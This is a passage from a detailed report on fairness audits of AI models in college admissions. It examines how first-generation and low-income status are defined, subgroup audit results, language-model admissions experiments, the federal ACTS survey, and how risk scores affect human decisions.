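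The study's most quoted finding is a 66% rise, from 2023 to 2024, in applicants who declined to state their race after the Supreme Court's ruling. The thesis doesn't make clear whether this is a rise in their number or in their share of all applicants. A 66% rise in the share would be striking, but a 66% rise in the number would mean that the share fell by about a fifth, because applications in the data rose by 102% over the same period, from 735 to 1,486. In *Can AI Transform Graduate Computer Science Admissions?*, a conference paper from the same project, Prakash and Seyam (2025) say that the trend began before the ruling and that a single year of later data is too little for strong claims.

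An applicant who leaves the race question blank also drops out of every combination that includes race. One blank answer barely affects a group of 400, but if a combination has only two admitted applicants and one of them leaves the question blank, the audit loses half of that combination's admitted applicants.

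## First-generation and low-income applicants

Auditors usually have enough first-generation and low-income applicants to study. The 2022–23 test data that Lee, Harvey and colleagues used included about 3,100 first-generation applicants and 5,000 who had received a fee waiver. Defining the groups is harder. Applicants report their sex and race in single questions, but a college has to work out who is first-generation or low-income from other answers, and each method produces a different group.

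### Who counts as first-generation

The Common Application has measured how much the definition of "first-generation" matters. In *First-generation status in context, part two*, Kim, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) sorted the 1,188,251 domestic applicants who used the platform in the 2022 season by several definitions. They started with the definition in federal law and then varied its details. Under federal law, an applicant is first-generation if neither parent has a bachelor's degree. If the applicant lived with and received support from only one parent, only that parent counts.

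| An applicant is first-generation if | Applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No parent attended college | 304,338 | 26% |
| No parent has an associate (two-year) degree or higher | 377,354 | 32% |
| No parent has a bachelor's degree (federal law) | 442,932 | 37% |
| No living caregiver at home has a bachelor's degree | 459,828 | 39% |
| No such caregiver has one from an American college | 519,659 | 44% |
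| No such caregiver earned one there before the applicant's birth | 606,001 | 51% |
| At most one parent has a bachelor's degree | 709,850 | 60% |

The choice of definition also changes the group's makeup. Depending on the definition, between 48% and 66% of first-generation applicants are eligible for a fee waiver, and between 45% and 58% are URM applicants. Kim and colleagues count 192 possible definitions from the variables they examined and recommend none of them, because the best one depends on the purpose. A counsellor who wants to know whether anyone at home can explain the application process might ask whether a caregiver attended an American college. A programme that helps students find jobs might care more about which careers their parents had.

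An audit's result can also depend on which definition of "first-generation" it uses. Suppose a model puts 30% of applicants whose parents never attended college in the Top pool and 50% of everyone else. With the Common Application's numbers, the narrowest definition gives a 20-point gap between first-generation and other applicants, the federal definition gives 14 points, and the broadest gives 9. The model and the applicants are the same in all three cases, so two colleges that publish gaps of 9 and 20 points may have identical models.

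The auditor can avoid much of this by reporting results for each level of parental education. According to Georgetown University, the Common Application's third paper on the subject concluded that a yes-or-no first-generation label discards a meaningful amount of information about students.

All these definitions rely on what applicants say about their families, and some applicants don't know enough to answer. Kim and colleagues report that 12% of applicants had limited information about at least one parent. Among domestic applicants, that would be about 143,000 people, a third as many as in the whole first-generation group under the federal definition. Treating a blank answer as "no degree" moves many of them into the first-generation group, while dropping them excludes applicants who may have had less help than most. Kim adds in Times Higher Education that nearly a third of students do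 not live with both biological parents, so it is often unclear whose degrees matter.

The Hechinger Report explains that specific questions about parents' education work better than asking applicants whether they are first-generation, because students may wrongly answer no if an aunt, uncle or older sibling went to college. Even these questions can miss a student raised by a stepparent.

### Stand-ins for family income

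Many applications do not ask for family income. The most precise figure usually comes from the federal student aid form, which also determines whether a student can get a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for low-income students. That form goes to the financial aid office, which many colleges keep separate from admissions so that officers cannot weigh an applicant's ability to pay. Most families who do not file the form are probably well off, but some are poor, so an auditor cannot safely treat a missing form as a sign of wealth.

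In the Association for Institutional Research's *Feedback to the Proposed Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS)*, a response to plans for a new federal survey, respondents named family income and parental education among the hardest items for colleges to retrieve, and counts by race and sex among the easiest. This may help explain why auditors often report on race and sex but seldom on class.

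Auditors without income data use substitutes, the closest of which is the application fee waiver. About 33% of domestic applicants on the Common Application were eligible for one in 2022. Applicants qualify in several ways, including having a family income low enough for free or reduced-price school meals. Because the waiver is a yes-or-no measure, it groups families just above the income limit with wealthy ones. It may also miss students who qualify but don't claim it.

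Parental education is a weaker substitute. Under the federal definition of first-generation, about 60% of first-generation applicants and 15% of the others were eligible for a fee waiver. Given the sizes of the two groups, about three in ten eligible applicants had a parent with a bachelor's degree, and an audit of first-generation applicants would leave them out. Using first-generation status instead also shrinks any gap by income. Suppose a model places 40% of fee-waiver applicants and 60% of everyone else in the Top pool, whatever their parents' education. The rate is then 48% for first-generation applicants and 57% for the others, so a 20-point gap by income appears as a 9-point gap.

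Neighbourhood is easy to measure because nearly every applicant gives an address, and an auditor can match the ZIP code to census figures without asking the family anything. But the figures describe the whole ZIP code, which can contain both rich and poor streets. In the Common Application's data, only 30% of applicants lived in a ZIP code with below-median income. Among first-generation applicants the share was at most 49% under any definition of the term, so most of them would not count as disadvantaged by this measure.

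A person's neighbourhood can reveal disadvantage that their individual attributes do not. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* reports that the median income of African American women in California was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in areas of middling deprivation and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit that stopped at race and sex would treat all these women as one group. The paper proposes comparing a model's results across areas with different levels of deprivation as well as across groups of people.

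Aid records are a better measure of income than any of these substitutes, and a college can use them without showing anyone's income to an admissions officer. An analyst outside the admissions office could match the model's scores to the records, subject to the legal limits on using them, and report only group averages. When that is impossible, the fee waiver is probably the best substitute, with parental education and neighbourhood reported separately rather than combined with it into a single "disadvantaged" category.

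### A model of direct admission to a school of science

*Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions* (Van Busum and Fang, 2024) is one of the few audits with separate results for first-generation applicants. It uses about 19,500 applications to the School of Science at a large urban university in Indianapolis, from autumn 2017 to spring 2023. Of the applicants, 24% were the first in their families to attend college. The model predicted whether the university would admit a student directly into the School of Science. Students admitted to the university but not to the school counted as negative cases, as did rejected applicants.

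The school used written admission requirements rather than holistic review, so the model mostly had to learn those requirements. At first, applicants needed a grade average of at least 3.0 and an SAT score of at least 1080. From spring 2021, first-year applicants could leave out their scores, but those who did needed a 3.3 average and evidence from their high school courses that they were ready for college mathematics. A few applicants met the requirements but were not directly admitted, for reasons such as an incomplete application or a disciplinary record.

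Van Busum and Fang used a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features and sets a cutoff that separates the two classes by as wide a margin as possible while tolerating some errors. The features were grades, test scores where available, age, sex, race, first-generation status, state residence, the number of campuses the student had applied to and whether the student was new to college. None of the features measured income. They trained the model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

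In the table, accuracy is from one such split, and capture rates are averaged over 500 random splits. The capture rate here is the share of directly admitted students whom the model also admitted.

| Data and inputs | Accuracy, first-generation | Accuracy, others | Capture rate, first-generation | Capture rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,600 applicants who had to send scores (grades and scores) | 87.3% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 91.6% |
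| 7,900 applicants after scores became optional (grades only) | 85.1% | 88.9% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| All 19,500 applicants (grades only) | 77.2% | 81.7% | 80.6% | 90.5% |

The researchers treated a difference of more than five percentage points as bias. By that standard, accuracy shows no bias against first-generation applicants in any of the three tests, but the capture rate shows bias in two. When the model had only grades for all 19,500 applicants, it rejected 19% of the first-generation students whom the school had admitted, twice the rate for other applicants. It also wrongly admitted 34% of the other applicants whom the school had turned down, compared with 29% of first-generation ones, so both kinds of error favoured students whose parents had been to college.

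A likely cause is that the model used parental education as a stand-in for test scores. The school had considered scores in deciding on most of these 19,500 applications, but they were not among the model's inputs. If first-generation applicants tended to have lower scores than others with the same grades, the model could improve its predictions by marking all of them down, including those with good scores. First-generation status was indeed one of its most influential features after grades and sex, though the school's criteria did not mention parents. Retraining the model without this field would have tested the explanation.

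Part of the gap may come from the choice of method. The school's original rule had two separate minimums, so a perfect SAT score could not make up for a grade average of 2.9. A weighted sum lets a high score offset a low average. A decision tree could learn two minimums almost exactly, and might have made far fewer errors for all applicants. Van Busum and Fang acknowledge that other methods might predict better, but they did not try any.

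The third test also does not isolate the effect of the scores, because it removed them and added 7,900 later applicants at the same time. Removing the scores from only the 11,600 earlier files would have isolated it. The 500 splits show that the gap does not depend on one unlucky split of the data, but they all came from the same six years at one school.

Van Busum and Fang also checked three broader fairness metrics and found few differences above five points, which they attribute to the model's high accuracy. Their definitions of two of the metrics may be another reason. They compared average scores among students the model predicted the school would admit, and separately among those it predicted the school would reject. The conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem concern students the school actually admitted or rejected. The first average leaves out any first-generation student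 the model wrongly rejects, so that metric could hardly reflect the errors that mattered most.

The school's policy change may have mattered more to first-generation applicants than anything in the model. Among the earlier applicants, first-generation students made up 18% of those who met the old grade and score minimums and 24% of those who would have met the new grade minimum.

### Invented applicants and language models

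An auditor who cannot get good records of real applicants can invent them. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) uses invented applicants to study how general-purpose language models treat socioeconomic facts. Unlike an admissions classifier, these models have had no training on a particular college's decisions, so any preference they show comes from their general training and the wording of the request.

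The researchers built 30,000 profiles. They assigned each applicant at random to one of five family income bands, then generated the other details with probabilities that depended on income. Income had a correlation of about 0.4 with SAT scores and about 0.15 with grades, in line with published research. Richer applicants were also more likely to attend private school and to report more activities, leadership roles and awards. Poorer applicants were more likely to be first-generation and eligible for a fee waiver. Half of the applicants got a ZIP code that matched their income band, and the rest got one from a different band.

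Each prompt told the model that it was on the admissions committee of a named college and asked it to reply only "admit" or "reject". There were 60 colleges, 20 in each of three selectivity bands. The prompt had two versions, one giving the college's band and the other its exact acceptance rate. The researchers ran the prompts on four small open models (Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1), for a total of 4.8 million decisions. Llama rejected nearly everyone, so they analysed only the other three.

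The table shows how much each fact multiplied the odds of admission, with the others held constant. The first number in each cell comes from requests that gave the selectivity band and the second from those that gave the exact rate.

| | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation | 1.89 / 3.12 | 5.75 / 5.97 | 10.30 / 6.96 |
| Fee waiver | 2.25 / 4.15 | 2.04 / 2.42 | 1.86 / 1.59 |
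| ZIP code one income band higher | 1.06 / 1.08 | 1.04 / 1.03 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Academic record one fifth higher in the ranking | 2.73 / 2.79 | 2.94 / 2.72 | 2.45 / 2.85 |

All three models strongly favoured first-generation and fee-waiver applicants, but by very different amounts. Being first-generation would raise a 10% chance of admission to 17% with Gemma, 39% with Mistral and 53% with Qwen, using the first numbers. With Qwen, it helped an applicant as much as a rise of more than two and a half steps on a five-step academic scale. Neighbourhood had little effect, slightly favouring applicants from richer ZIP codes. An auditor who used ZIP codes as the only measure of income would have missed the preference for poorer applicants and reported a small preference for richer ones.

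In a second experiment with about 240,000 requests, the researchers asked the models for a short justification with each decision. The results were mixed, although the paper's abstract says that the justifications strengthened the preference for disadvantaged applicants. The effect of being first-generation fell in all three models (from 10.30 to 7.22 in Qwen, for example), while the effect of a fee waiver rose in Gemma and Qwen and fell in Mistral. Llama, which had rejected almost everyone, now admitted applicants at plausible rates.

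Nghiem and colleagues then had another language model label 60,000 of the justifications. It labeled about 46% of those for applicants who were not first-generation as counting that status against them. Admissions officers using holistic review may give credit for overcoming hardship, but they do not normally penalize applicants for having educated parents, and the researchers regard this penalty as a departure from real practice.

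The models' admission rates also poorly matched the number of places available. Mistral admitted more than 40% of applicants even to colleges that accept fewer than 15%. Gemma admitted 74% of applicants to the least selective colleges when given only their selectivity band, and 33% when given the exact acceptance rate. This is unsurprising because a model that judges one profile at a time cannot track how many applicants it has already admitted.

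The main advantage of invented profiles is that auditors can create as many as they need. A college might receive two applications a year from first-generation Native American women, but a researcher can generate 10,000 and change one fact at a time in each. Invented profiles also put no applicant's privacy at risk, and auditors know the true income in every profile because they chose it.

Synthetic profiles may not resemble real applicants. They contain only the relationships that their designers put in, and real first-generation applicants may differ from others in ways that nobody thought to include. These profiles had no essays or recommendation letters, which might explain a weak year or a job after school. There were also no college decisions to compare with the model's, so the researchers could not calculate a capture rate or check calibration. The large number of requests can make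 the results look more certain than they are. The 95% interval for Qwen's first-generation effect runs from 10.1 to 10.5, but this reflects only chance variation among profiles of this type, not how well they resemble real applicants. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and Nghiem and colleagues caution that others may behave differently.

Auditors can therefore use invented profiles to test whether a tool reacts to a label such as "first-generation", and how strongly. To find out how many real students would gain or lose, they need the college's own files.

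### Applicants from richer and poorer regions

In the mathematical model in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes*, racial preferences can benefit URM applicants from a rich region to the disadvantage of other applicants from a poor one. The model assumes that applicants' academic preparation depends on where they live and not on their race, that URM applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, and that a selective college reserves a quota of places for them.

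An invented example shows how this can happen. A college has 200 places and 2,000 applicants. Of its 400 URM applicants, 300 come from the poor region and 100 from the rich one. Of the other 1,600 applicants, 400 come from the poor region and 1,200 from the rich one. Scores are spread evenly from 40 to 90 in the poor region and from 50 to 100 in the rich one, regardless of race. If the college takes the 200 highest scores, the cutoff is about 92, and it admits 15 URM applicants and nobody from the poor region.

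Suppose the university reserves 40 places for URM applicants, in proportion to their share of the pool. Their cutoff falls to 87.5, and the cutoff for everyone else rises to about 93. The chance of admission rises from 15% to 25% for URM applicants from the rich region, but only from 0% to 5% for those from the poor region. Non-URM applicants from the poor region still have no chance, and one who scores 90 is rejected while a URM applicant from the rich region who scores 88 is admitted.

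The paper also concludes that this kind of harm is less likely when the regions are more unequal and more likely when the quota is larger. The first conclusion does not hold in the example. If scores in the poor region ran from 45 to 95 instead, the cutoffs would be much closer together, at 91 and 94.

This argument is theoretical and is not evidence about any college, and racial quotas have been illegal in American admissions since 1978. To keep the mathematics simple, the paper also makes the strong assumption that race has no effect on preparation within a region. But in the simulation of law school admissions discussed earlier, most minority students at top schools came from comparatively affluent backgrounds, which is consistent with the argument. A classifier trained on decisions from before 2023 could reproduce this pattern. An auditor who reported only that URM applicants had a high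 selection rate would miss that the poorer ones were doing badly. Splitting the URM group by fee waiver or region would show this, if each part had enough people.

### The federal admissions survey

The federal government has tried to collect much of the data that such a split requires. On 7 August 2025 President Trump directed the Education Department to expand its reporting requirements within 120 days, to show whether colleges still considered race after the 2023 ruling. The department then added the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) to the surveys that colleges must complete to take part in federal student aid. ACTS covers about 2,200 four-year colleges with selective admissions, according to NACAC (2026), the association of college admission counsellors.

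Colleges had to report how many people applied, were admitted and enrolled for each combination of race and sex. They also had to split these counts by test scores, high school grades, family income, Pell Grant eligibility and parental education. The first survey covered the current year and the previous six, so that the government could compare admissions before and after the ruling. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) Package* (2025) provides for a second collection in 2026–27.

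Collecting data on class proved difficult. IHEP, the Institute for Higher Education Policy, asked beforehand how the Education Department would define first-generation students. After the survey opened in December 2025, the department changed the format for reporting income, so colleges that had already started had to redo the work, according to IHEP's *All the ways ED's latest admissions data collection went wrong*. In a survey that IHEP cites, 74% of staff who handle colleges' data said interpreting the definitions and guidance was a moderate or major challenge.

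The Urban Institute and the Association for Institutional Research later surveyed 596 institutions for *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (Keller, 2026). Alonso (2026) reports in *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* that only 17% had all seven years of undergraduate data. Some had changed software or lost the staff who knew where the records were. Others had not kept data on applicants who never enrolled, because of their own or their state's record-retention rules. About two-thirds needed at least the 200 hours the department had estimated, and 87% said ambiguous definitions made the job harder. Colleges that struggled may have been more likely to respond, but even if the share with complete data were much higher than 17%, the seven-year comparison would still have large gaps.

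Seventeen states sued in March 2026, and on 3 April a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the department from enforcing the survey against their public colleges while the case continued. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, found that the government probably had the authority to collect the data, and even to use them to look for illegal discrimination, but faulted the "rushed and chaotic manner" in which it had introduced the survey. The department had skipped its usual expert review to meet the president's deadline and given only cursory answers to colleges' objections. By then, two associations that represent universities, including private ones, had asked to join the case.

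The government has also sought more detailed records from individual universities. The Justice Department sued Harvard for admissions files, saying it needed them to check that the university had stopped using affirmative action. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 2 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Harvard over federal demand for admissions data* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now* explains that the government had not taken certain steps the law requires before suing. The decision therefore does not settle whether the government can obtain the files.

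### Why counts cannot explain decisions or test a model

Even complete survey counts would not show why a college admitted fewer people from one group than from another. Suppose two colleges each have 1,000 first-generation applicants and 1,000 others, and each admits 90 from the first group and 180 from the second. At the first college, 300 first-generation applicants and 600 others have strong grades, and the college admits 30% of the strong applicants from each group. At the second, 600 applicants in each group have strong grades, but the college admits 15% of the strong first-generation applicants and 30% of the strong others. The two colleges have identical counts by parental education, but only the second treats similar applicants differently.

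Splitting the counts by parental education and grades together would distinguish these two colleges, but splitting them by each factor separately would not. No table could cover everything that officers consider, such as intended major, essays and letters, and adding factors would soon make the cells too small to interpret. Saylor mentions using the counts to identify colleges that deserve a closer look, which is reasonable provided that investigators do not treat a gap as proof.

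The counts are even less useful for auditing a model, because they include no model scores and no record of who was in the Top pool. Without these, nobody can calculate a capture rate, a false positive rate or calibration. The counts also do not show whether a college used a model. A researcher could compare a college's admission rates for first-generation applicants before and after it adopted one, but the applicants, the number of places and the test policy may have changed in the same year.

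To test a model on first-generation or low-income applicants, an auditor needs files that link each applicant's score, the college's decision and the family information. Without the files of rejected applicants, the auditor cannot count the people whom the model ranked high and the college turned down. Some of the colleges in the survey had deleted these files. A college that plans to audit a model would have to change its rules on keeping files before the admissions cycle it wants to study, and decide in the same year which questions about parents and income to ask.

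## From the model's score to the admission decision

A subgroup audit usually stops at the model's predicted probabilities, but only the admission decisions matter to applicants. The office converts each probability into a score from 1 to 10, shows the score to an officer and puts the files in some order. The officer then judges the application. A gap between groups can shrink or grow at any of these steps.

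### Converting probabilities into tenths

Scores from 1 to 10 don't preserve the distances between probabilities. If the top tenth starts at a probability of 0.20, applicants at 0.21 and 0.90 both get a 10, while one at 0.19 gets a 9.

The choice of cut-off also changes the size of gaps between groups. Suppose the estimates for group A are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30 and those for group B from 0.08 to 0.28, an average gap of two percentage points. A cut-off at 0.20 puts 50% of group A and 40% of group B above the line, a gap of ten percentage points. A cut-off at 0.05 puts everybody above the line, and the gap disappears.

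Converting probabilities to deciles can also spoil a model's calibration. Suppose the top decile holds 80 applicants from group A, each with a 50% chance of admission, and 20 from group B, each with a 25% chance. If the office gives its officers one expected admission rate for the decile, that rate will be 45%. This is five points too low for group A and 20 points too high for group B, although every original estimate was right.

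McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, examined a similar conversion of scores into categories at Centennial College in Ontario. The college uses an early-warning system to find new students who may not complete their programmes, so it can offer them support. The researchers rebuilt the system from the college's records and design documents and tested it on 15,461 students. The system estimates each student's chance of success, then labels the lowest 23% High Risk, the next 27% Medium Risk and the rest Low Risk.

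The paper reports that this step widened the gap between men and women in the High Risk group from 36% to 40%, but doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. Of the students who failed to complete, 74% of the men and 63% of the women had the High Risk label. The researchers blame the fixed quotas, which label 23% of students High Risk regardless of how many are actually at risk, and suggest testing cut-offs based on calibrated probabilities instead. They had no data on who received support, so they can't say whether women who needed it went without. Scoring applicants in tenths also sets fixed quotas, since 10% of applicants get a 10 in both strong and weak years.

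### Display and reading order

The effect of a score also depends on how the office presents it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis lists four arrangements: no algorithmic information, a prediction, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that dictates the outcome. Adding a recommendation to a prediction can change decisions considerably. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, probably because it reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. An admissions officer who sees only a score of 7 out of 10 has less of this protection.

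Reading files in score order can turn a gap in scores into a gap in admissions, even if officers give the score no weight. Suppose officers have 500 places, make offers as they read, and would like to admit 300 applicants from the first half of the pile and 250 from the second. They fill the last place before reaching 50 of the applicants they would have admitted, so one in five of those in the second half gets no offer. A group with 20% of its wanted applicants in the second half loses 4% of its offers, compared with 16% for a group with 80% there. An office can avoid most of this effect by making no offers until it has read every file.

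### A randomised test of the scores

Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested whether the score an officer sees changes the decision. Deliberately showing officers understated scores for some applicants would have been unethical, so the researchers used the disagreement between their two models, neither of which was known to give worse scores.

Each of the 19,545 regular applications in the 2021–22 cycle received a score from both models. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model it came from. They could use it to read high-scoring files first or to find files that might otherwise get little attention, but no score automatically admitted or eliminated an applicant.

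The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. For each of them, the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The scores were about two tenths apart on average, and one tenth apart for 6,375 applicants. The models gave different scores most often in the middle of the ranking.

Officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect is 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of "algorithmic sensitivity", meaning that the decision on the same applicant changes with the score shown.

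If officers relied on the score, the effect should have grown with the gap between the two scores. The researchers found no such pattern, but their table gives the effects the wrong sign where the first model's score was higher, as the admission rates beside them show. The results below use the corrected signs and combine both directions.

| Distance between the scores | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference (points) |
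|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tenth | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 |
| 2 tenths | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 |
| 3 tenths | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 |
| 4 tenths | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 |
| 5 tenths | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 |
| 6 tenths | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 |

The pattern is less tidy than the paper suggests. The effect grows up to three tenths, where chance would produce so large a difference only about once in a thousand trials. It almost vanishes at four tenths and reverses at five. The reversal rests on 12 admitted people, 11 of whom had the lower score shown. Officers have no obvious reason to follow a score three tenths higher but react against one five tenths higher, so chance probably explains much of the pattern. The overall estimate of 0.42 points does not contain the mistake and remains the best guide.

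The models disagreed mostly about applicants with little chance of admission, among whom an effect might be hard to detect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for 3,561 applicants who received different scores from the models, including at least one 9 or 10. They report an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but the admission rates in their table imply an increase of 0.5 points, from about 9.2% to 9.7%. With a standard error of about one point, neither estimate can be distinguished from zero.

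### Results by group

The second model scored URM applicants 0.48 tenths higher on average than the first model did, and first-generation applicants 0.51 tenths higher. The researchers checked whether seeing the higher score helped applicants in these and other groups.

| Group | Applicants with differing scores | Effect of the higher score (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 1,740 | +1.56 | 1.24 |
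| Not URM | 12,565 | +0.25 | 0.34 |
| Women | 4,210 | +0.02 | 0.72 |
| Men | 10,095 | +0.57 | 0.36 |
| First-generation | 2,342 | +0.52 | 0.88 |
| Not first-generation | 11,963 | +0.40 | 0.36 |
| International | 3,540 | +0.13 | 0.32 |
| Domestic | 10,765 | +0.49 | 0.43 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The result for first-generation applicants shows how a gap in scores can lead to a much smaller gap in admissions. If seeing a score 0.2 higher raises the chance of admission by 0.52 percentage points, seeing one 0.05 higher raises it by about 0.13. Among the 3,285 first-generation applicants, that would mean about four more offers under the second model than under the first, or about 19 more at the upper end of the 95% interval.

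The estimate for URM applicants is six times the estimate for everyone else, but a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The experiment therefore leaves open whether officers relied on the score much more when reading URM files.

The researchers did not report an effect for legacy applicants, and there would have been too few legacies to estimate one precisely. If they made up 3% of the round, as in the 2023 study's test data, only about 430 of them would have had differing scores, and the standard error would have been roughly twice as large as for URM applicants.

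### How far the null result reaches

The 95% interval for the overall effect runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. The researchers correctly say that this rules out effects much larger than one point. But the university admitted only 5.4% of all applicants in the experiment and about 4% of those with differing scores. A 1.1-point increase, which the data can't exclude, would raise a 4.0% chance of admission by roughly a quarter, and applicants would probably not consider that small.

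A bigger limitation is that the experiment compared two models' scores, and no officer worked without a score. The models had the same inputs and were trained on overlapping sets of past decisions, so they share many faults. For example, both ranked international applicants low. If low scores discouraged officers from looking closely at international files, this would have happened with either model, and the experiment would not have detected it. Hiding the score for a random share of applicants would have tested this.

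The result could also mean either that officers largely ignored the score or that they relied on it but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. In the second case, a larger or more consistent gap could still affect them. Lee, Alvero and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right. They also stress that officers at this university are experienced and get the score as a rough guide, so offices with less time or stricter rules might behave differently. They say the study does not show that the models are fair or that the officers were correcting the models' errors.

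### Officials in courts and child welfare

Kentucky introduced a default bail recommendation based on a defendant's risk score. Albright, in a study summarised by Lee, Alvero and colleagues, found that judges overrode the default to set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants with similar scores, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention. Something similar could happen in admissions if officers accepted a score of 8 for one group but looked for reasons to doubt it for another. An audit of the model alone would miss this because the unfairness would lie in how officers responded to the score.

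*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges responded to the scores but used their discretion to be lenient to young defendants with high ones. An earlier version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Racial disparities might have increased slightly, and defendants under 23 would have seen the largest rise in relative incarceration.

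Judges' discretion can also make decisions worse. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 90% of bail judges who could overrule an algorithm did worse than it did. Nobody can make quite the same comparison in admissions, because colleges have no outcome data on the applicants they rejected.

The best-known example of officials narrowing a disparity comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a score helps child welfare workers decide which reports to investigate. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) corrected their earlier figures after the county sent them better data. If the county had followed the score automatically, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children reported and 50.0% of white children reported, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers who used the score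 investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

However, the gap was only 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool. The workers avoided a disparity that the score alone would have created, but the gap in their own decisions hardly changed. The 17.9-point figure also depends on the assumption that the county would have investigated every child in the highest risk category. That category included 58% of the children, more than the workers chose to investigate.

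Two later trials compared decisions made with and without a score, which the admissions experiment could not do. They gave officials a score for some randomly chosen cases and none for the others. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covered 4,681 families reported to a child protection agency. Teams investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, but hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in families whose score the teams could see. With the score, workers were also less likely to investigate Black children whom the tool rated low-risk, though Grimon and Mills are cautious about that finding because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The other trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and found no evidence that the score widened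 racial disparities.

These trials are better evidence about the effect of having a score than anything yet available for admissions, but their findings do not transfer easily. Child protection researchers can count later injuries, while universities have no outcome outside their own decisions that would show whether they chose well. Admissions officials are also distributing something that applicants want, whereas families would often rather avoid an investigation.

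### Several universities at once

Students apply to several colleges, so their prospects depend on all of those colleges' decisions. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) uses a simulation of competing lenders to distinguish the fairness of one organisation from the fairness of the whole system it belongs to. *Systemic Fairness and College Admissions* (2026) examines systemic fairness in university admissions.

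*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) shows mathematically how organisations that each treat groups equally can together produce an unequal result. The researchers model lenders, but they say the result also applies to colleges. Suppose two colleges use models to decide admissions, and each model captures 80% of the qualified applicants in every group. An audit of capture rates at either college would find nothing wrong. For most applicants, each college has trained its model on its own records, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Both models therefore miss only 4% (20% × 20%) of the qualified applicants among them, and the other 96% get at least one offer.

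Neither college has enough first-generation applicants to train on, so both use the same outside company's model for them. That model misses the same 20% of people at both colleges, and only 80% of qualified first-generation applicants get an offer anywhere. The gap between the groups is 16 points. In general, it is

gap = σ₁σ₂ × |ρ_A − ρ_B|

where ρ_A and ρ_B measure how strongly the two colleges' decisions about qualified applicants are correlated within each group. For a college that misses a share β of them, σ = √(β(1 − β)). With β = 0.2 at both colleges, σ₁σ₂ is 0.16. The correlation is 1 for first-generation applicants and 0 for the others, which gives the 16 points. The gap can reach 20 points if the two colleges never miss the same person in one group and always do in the other.

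More accurate models reduce the largest possible gap, but colleges that buy the same commercial tool can widen the actual gap if the tool makes their mistakes overlap more for some groups than for others. A single model could have a similar effect within a university if it replaced the separate judgments of many departments. *Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions* (Fish, Sen and Ziani, 2025) observes that automated systems are often easier to run centrally and sometimes have to be.

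A gap can also appear when the colleges don't share a model. If each college admits 80% of its qualified applicants and the models' mistakes are unrelated, 96% of qualified applicants get an offer in a group that applies to both colleges, compared with 80% in a group that applies to only one. Equalising capture rates at each college separately would not close this gap and could widen it. When Gradwohl and colleagues adjusted models trained on real loan data to equalise each lender's capture rates across groups, the gap between groups across the two lenders combined often grew.

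The figures for colleges are illustrative and probably overstate the problem for tools that only sort files, since an applicant the model ranks low may still get an offer. The mathematics also assumes that both colleges agree on who is qualified, but real colleges may want different students. To measure the effect, an auditor would need to know where each student applied and what every college decided, and no single admissions office has those records.
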